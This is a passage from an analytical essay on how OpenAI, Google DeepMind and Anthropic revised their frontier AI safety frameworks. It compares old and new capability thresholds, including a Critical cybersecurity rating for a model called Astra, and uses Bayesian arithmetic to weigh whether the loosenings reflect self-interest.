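It isn't clear that the July edit kept any model below the threshold. METR later estimated that progress was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with AI responsible for about 80 percent of the increase. On those estimates, progress without AI would have been about 1.18 times the earlier rate, and AI had raised it by a factor of about 1.6. The observed rate would therefore have fallen short of the threshold under the old wording too, though a company that *expected* a doubling could still have crossed it under either version.

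### What OpenAI's old and new rules would have required of Astra

OpenAI's April 2025 revision made the Critical level in cybersecurity stricter in some ways and looser in others. The revision as a whole is generally seen as a retreat, mostly because it removed the ban on releasing models above medium risk.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting unknown flaws | Across all software projects | In many well-defended, real-world critical systems |
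| Planning new kinds of attack | On well-defended targets, given only a general goal | The same |
| Further development | Only if the risk after safeguards is High or below | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
| Release | Only if the risk after safeguards is medium or below | Only if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk |
| How OpenAI judges safeguards | It repeats the ability tests on the safeguarded model | It reviews a report on the safeguards and how well they work |

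Taken literally, the "across all software projects" condition would exclude a model that could break into every bank and power station but failed against one obscure program. Astra would not have met this condition, because it solved none of the seven hardest challenges that Irregular set. When OpenAI explained the Critical rating in September 2026, it described a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems", which matches the 2025 wording. Under the 2023 text, OpenAI could have rated Astra Critical only by relying on the other condition, about new kinds of attack.

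If OpenAI had kept the 2023 wording, it could therefore have argued that Astra was only High and continued developing it. OpenAI stopped work in August 2026, possibly because of an edit it had made 16 months earlier, when no model was close to the threshold. Critics had asked for a change like this. Mowshowitz had written in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that the Critical thresholds seemed too high, and a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum had hoped in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* that the finished version would lower them.

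The old release rule would have been stricter in one respect. Astra clearly met the 2023 definition of High, so OpenAI could have released it only if safeguards reduced the risk to medium. The public version might have qualified, since it rarely produced a demonstration exploit. The version for vetted specialists nearly always produced one, so OpenAI could have rated its risk medium only by counting the vetting as a safeguard.

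OpenAI now describes repeating the ability tests on the safeguarded model as a "flawed approach". This criticism has merit, because a model that refuses nearly every dangerous request will score very low on a test of ability, even if a persistent attacker can still get past its safeguards. Reviewing each safeguard separately should catch this. But OpenAI could have kept publishing the old score beside the new report, which would have taken little effort and given outsiders a number to track.

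Other Critical thresholds also became harder to reach. In biology, the 2023 text counted a model as Critical if it let anyone create a known threat. The 2025 text counts only new threats and full automation, so a model that could guide a complete beginner through making a known pathogen would no longer be Critical. In AI research, OpenAI's 2023 example was a model that could find and verify, by itself, a way to double computing efficiency. Under the 2025 text, a model must either be a superhuman research scientist or produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the shorter time. At that pace, if "several months" means three, about three generations of models would go by before the company could confirm that it had crossed the threshold.

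### Persuasion leaves one framework and enters another

In 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks and weapons. A model counted as Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, an ability OpenAI called "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". In 2025, OpenAI removed the category. Its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

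OpenAI justified excluding persuasion by saying that it didn't meet the framework's five criteria. A tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. But OpenAI published these criteria in the same document in which it used them to exclude persuasion. It also pointed to its definition of severe harm, which had barely changed since the version that included persuasion. OpenAI makes a reasonable argument that manipulation does its damage slowly and that society has to deal with much of it, but it didn't present evidence that models were less persuasive than it had feared. It may have learned that persuasion belonged in a different document, which is different from learning that the danger is smaller.

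OpenAI now has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its legal duties in California and the EU. The company's announcement lists harmful manipulation among the risks the document covers. Regulation seems to have restored some attention to a danger that OpenAI had dropped from its main framework.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, made three changes in 2025 that tightened its framework. It first attached a recommended level of security to its capability levels, which the first version of the framework had lacked. In September, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion, DeepMind added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation. It also extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its advanced levels for AI research.

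However, Google DeepMind also removed the dates from its baseline for AI progress, the unexplained edit that Stelling and colleagues noticed. Without dates, the baseline can change over time. If the rate of progress was 1 from 2020 to 2024 and later rose to 1.5, a company that used the later years as its baseline would need a rate of 3 to find a doubling, while the original wording required only 2.

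### The rewrite OpenAI has announced

OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical threshold. In August 2026, when Astra may already have reached it, OpenAI said it needed a broader approach than the existing framework. The Next Web reported that most of the framework dated from 2023 and no longer suited the models OpenAI was building.

Some revision was unavoidable, whether the company was honest or biased, because the framework has only two levels and Astra reached the top one in cybersecurity. A model twice as good at breaking into computers would get the same rating.

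No new edition seems to have appeared by the end of November. On 18 November, OpenAI described some of its new practices, which are stricter than its old ones. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. OpenAI also thinks it should train its most advanced models without live internet access. It can change these practices without amending a threshold.

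At the end of the month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first limit would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

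The five questions will be hard to apply to the rewrite, because OpenAI is writing it with full knowledge of Astra and of the models that follow. Those models will probably be Critical too, so the existing promise to halt applies to all of them until OpenAI specifies its standard. Outsiders can most usefully check whether the new text keeps a duty to stop, and whether they could tell when that duty applies.

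### How much a run of loosenings should count

Lakatos's advice to judge a series of changes can be put into numbers. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20 percent chance that self-interest drives a company's revisions, and an 80 percent chance that the company is honestly learning. An honest learner should find its thresholds too strict about as often as too lenient, so it loosens half the time. A company driven by self-interest, whether its staff realise it or not, loosens 90 percent of the time. Bayes' rule gives the new odds after each revision:

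new odds of self-interest = old odds × (chance that a self-interested company makes this change ÷ chance that an honest one does)

Suppose the probability that a company is self-interested starts at 20 percent, which means odds of 0.25. If a self-interested company loosens its threshold in 90 percent of revisions and an honest one in 50 percent, each loosening multiplies the odds by 1.8, which is weak evidence. Five independent loosenings multiply them by 1.8⁵, or about 19, which brings the odds to 4.7 and the probability to about 83 percent. One tightening then divides the odds by 5, because a self-interested company tightens in only 10 percent of revisions and an honest one in 50 percent. The probability falls back to about 49 percent.

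A single tightening therefore counts for almost as much as three loosenings. A self-interested company can easily look honest by tightening a rule without restricting what it does. Anthropic's new duty to disclose redactions should barely change the odds that the company is honest, because it was already disclosing them, and a self-interested company would make such a change about as readily as an honest one. OpenAI's lower bar for Critical in cybersecurity deserves more weight, because it later helped to stop the company's work on its best model.

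Version 3.4 is looser in several places, but if those changes all came from one decision to protect commercial secrets, they are not independent, and an outsider should count them as one piece of evidence. Five changes with a single cause raise the probability only from 20 to 31 percent.

The developers' best reply is that an honest company might loosen its thresholds much more than half the time when it revises them. Anthropic says it set some early thresholds as cautious placeholders when it knew little about the danger. A company that deliberately starts too strict will mostly loosen its thresholds as it learns. If an honest company loosens them 70 percent of the time, five loosenings raise the probability that the company is acting out of self-interest to only about 47 percent.

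### Where the developers' defence fits

This reply fits some revisions well. Anthropic had described its early trigger for self-copying models as provisional, and it could plausibly have learned from a year of rushed tests to leave six months between them. OpenAI's criticism of its old way of judging safeguards would be right whichever model came next. In each case, the company could point to something it had learned from using the old rule.

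The defence that a revised threshold reflects learning fits less well where the company had its reason long before it acted. Anthropic's argument about insiders was as good in October 2024 as in May 2025, and the main change was that a model was about to need the protection. The defence is also weak for the lower AI research threshold. Anthropic had made that threshold a distinct level less than a year earlier, after 18 months of experience with its policy, so it was not an early placeholder. Anthropic then learned that it was getting hard to show its models were below the threshold.

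That can still be a good reason to replace a threshold, since a rule that depends on subjective judgment is a poor one. Anthropic could have made this explanation much easier to believe by promising to keep reporting whether its next few models could do an entry-level researcher's job.
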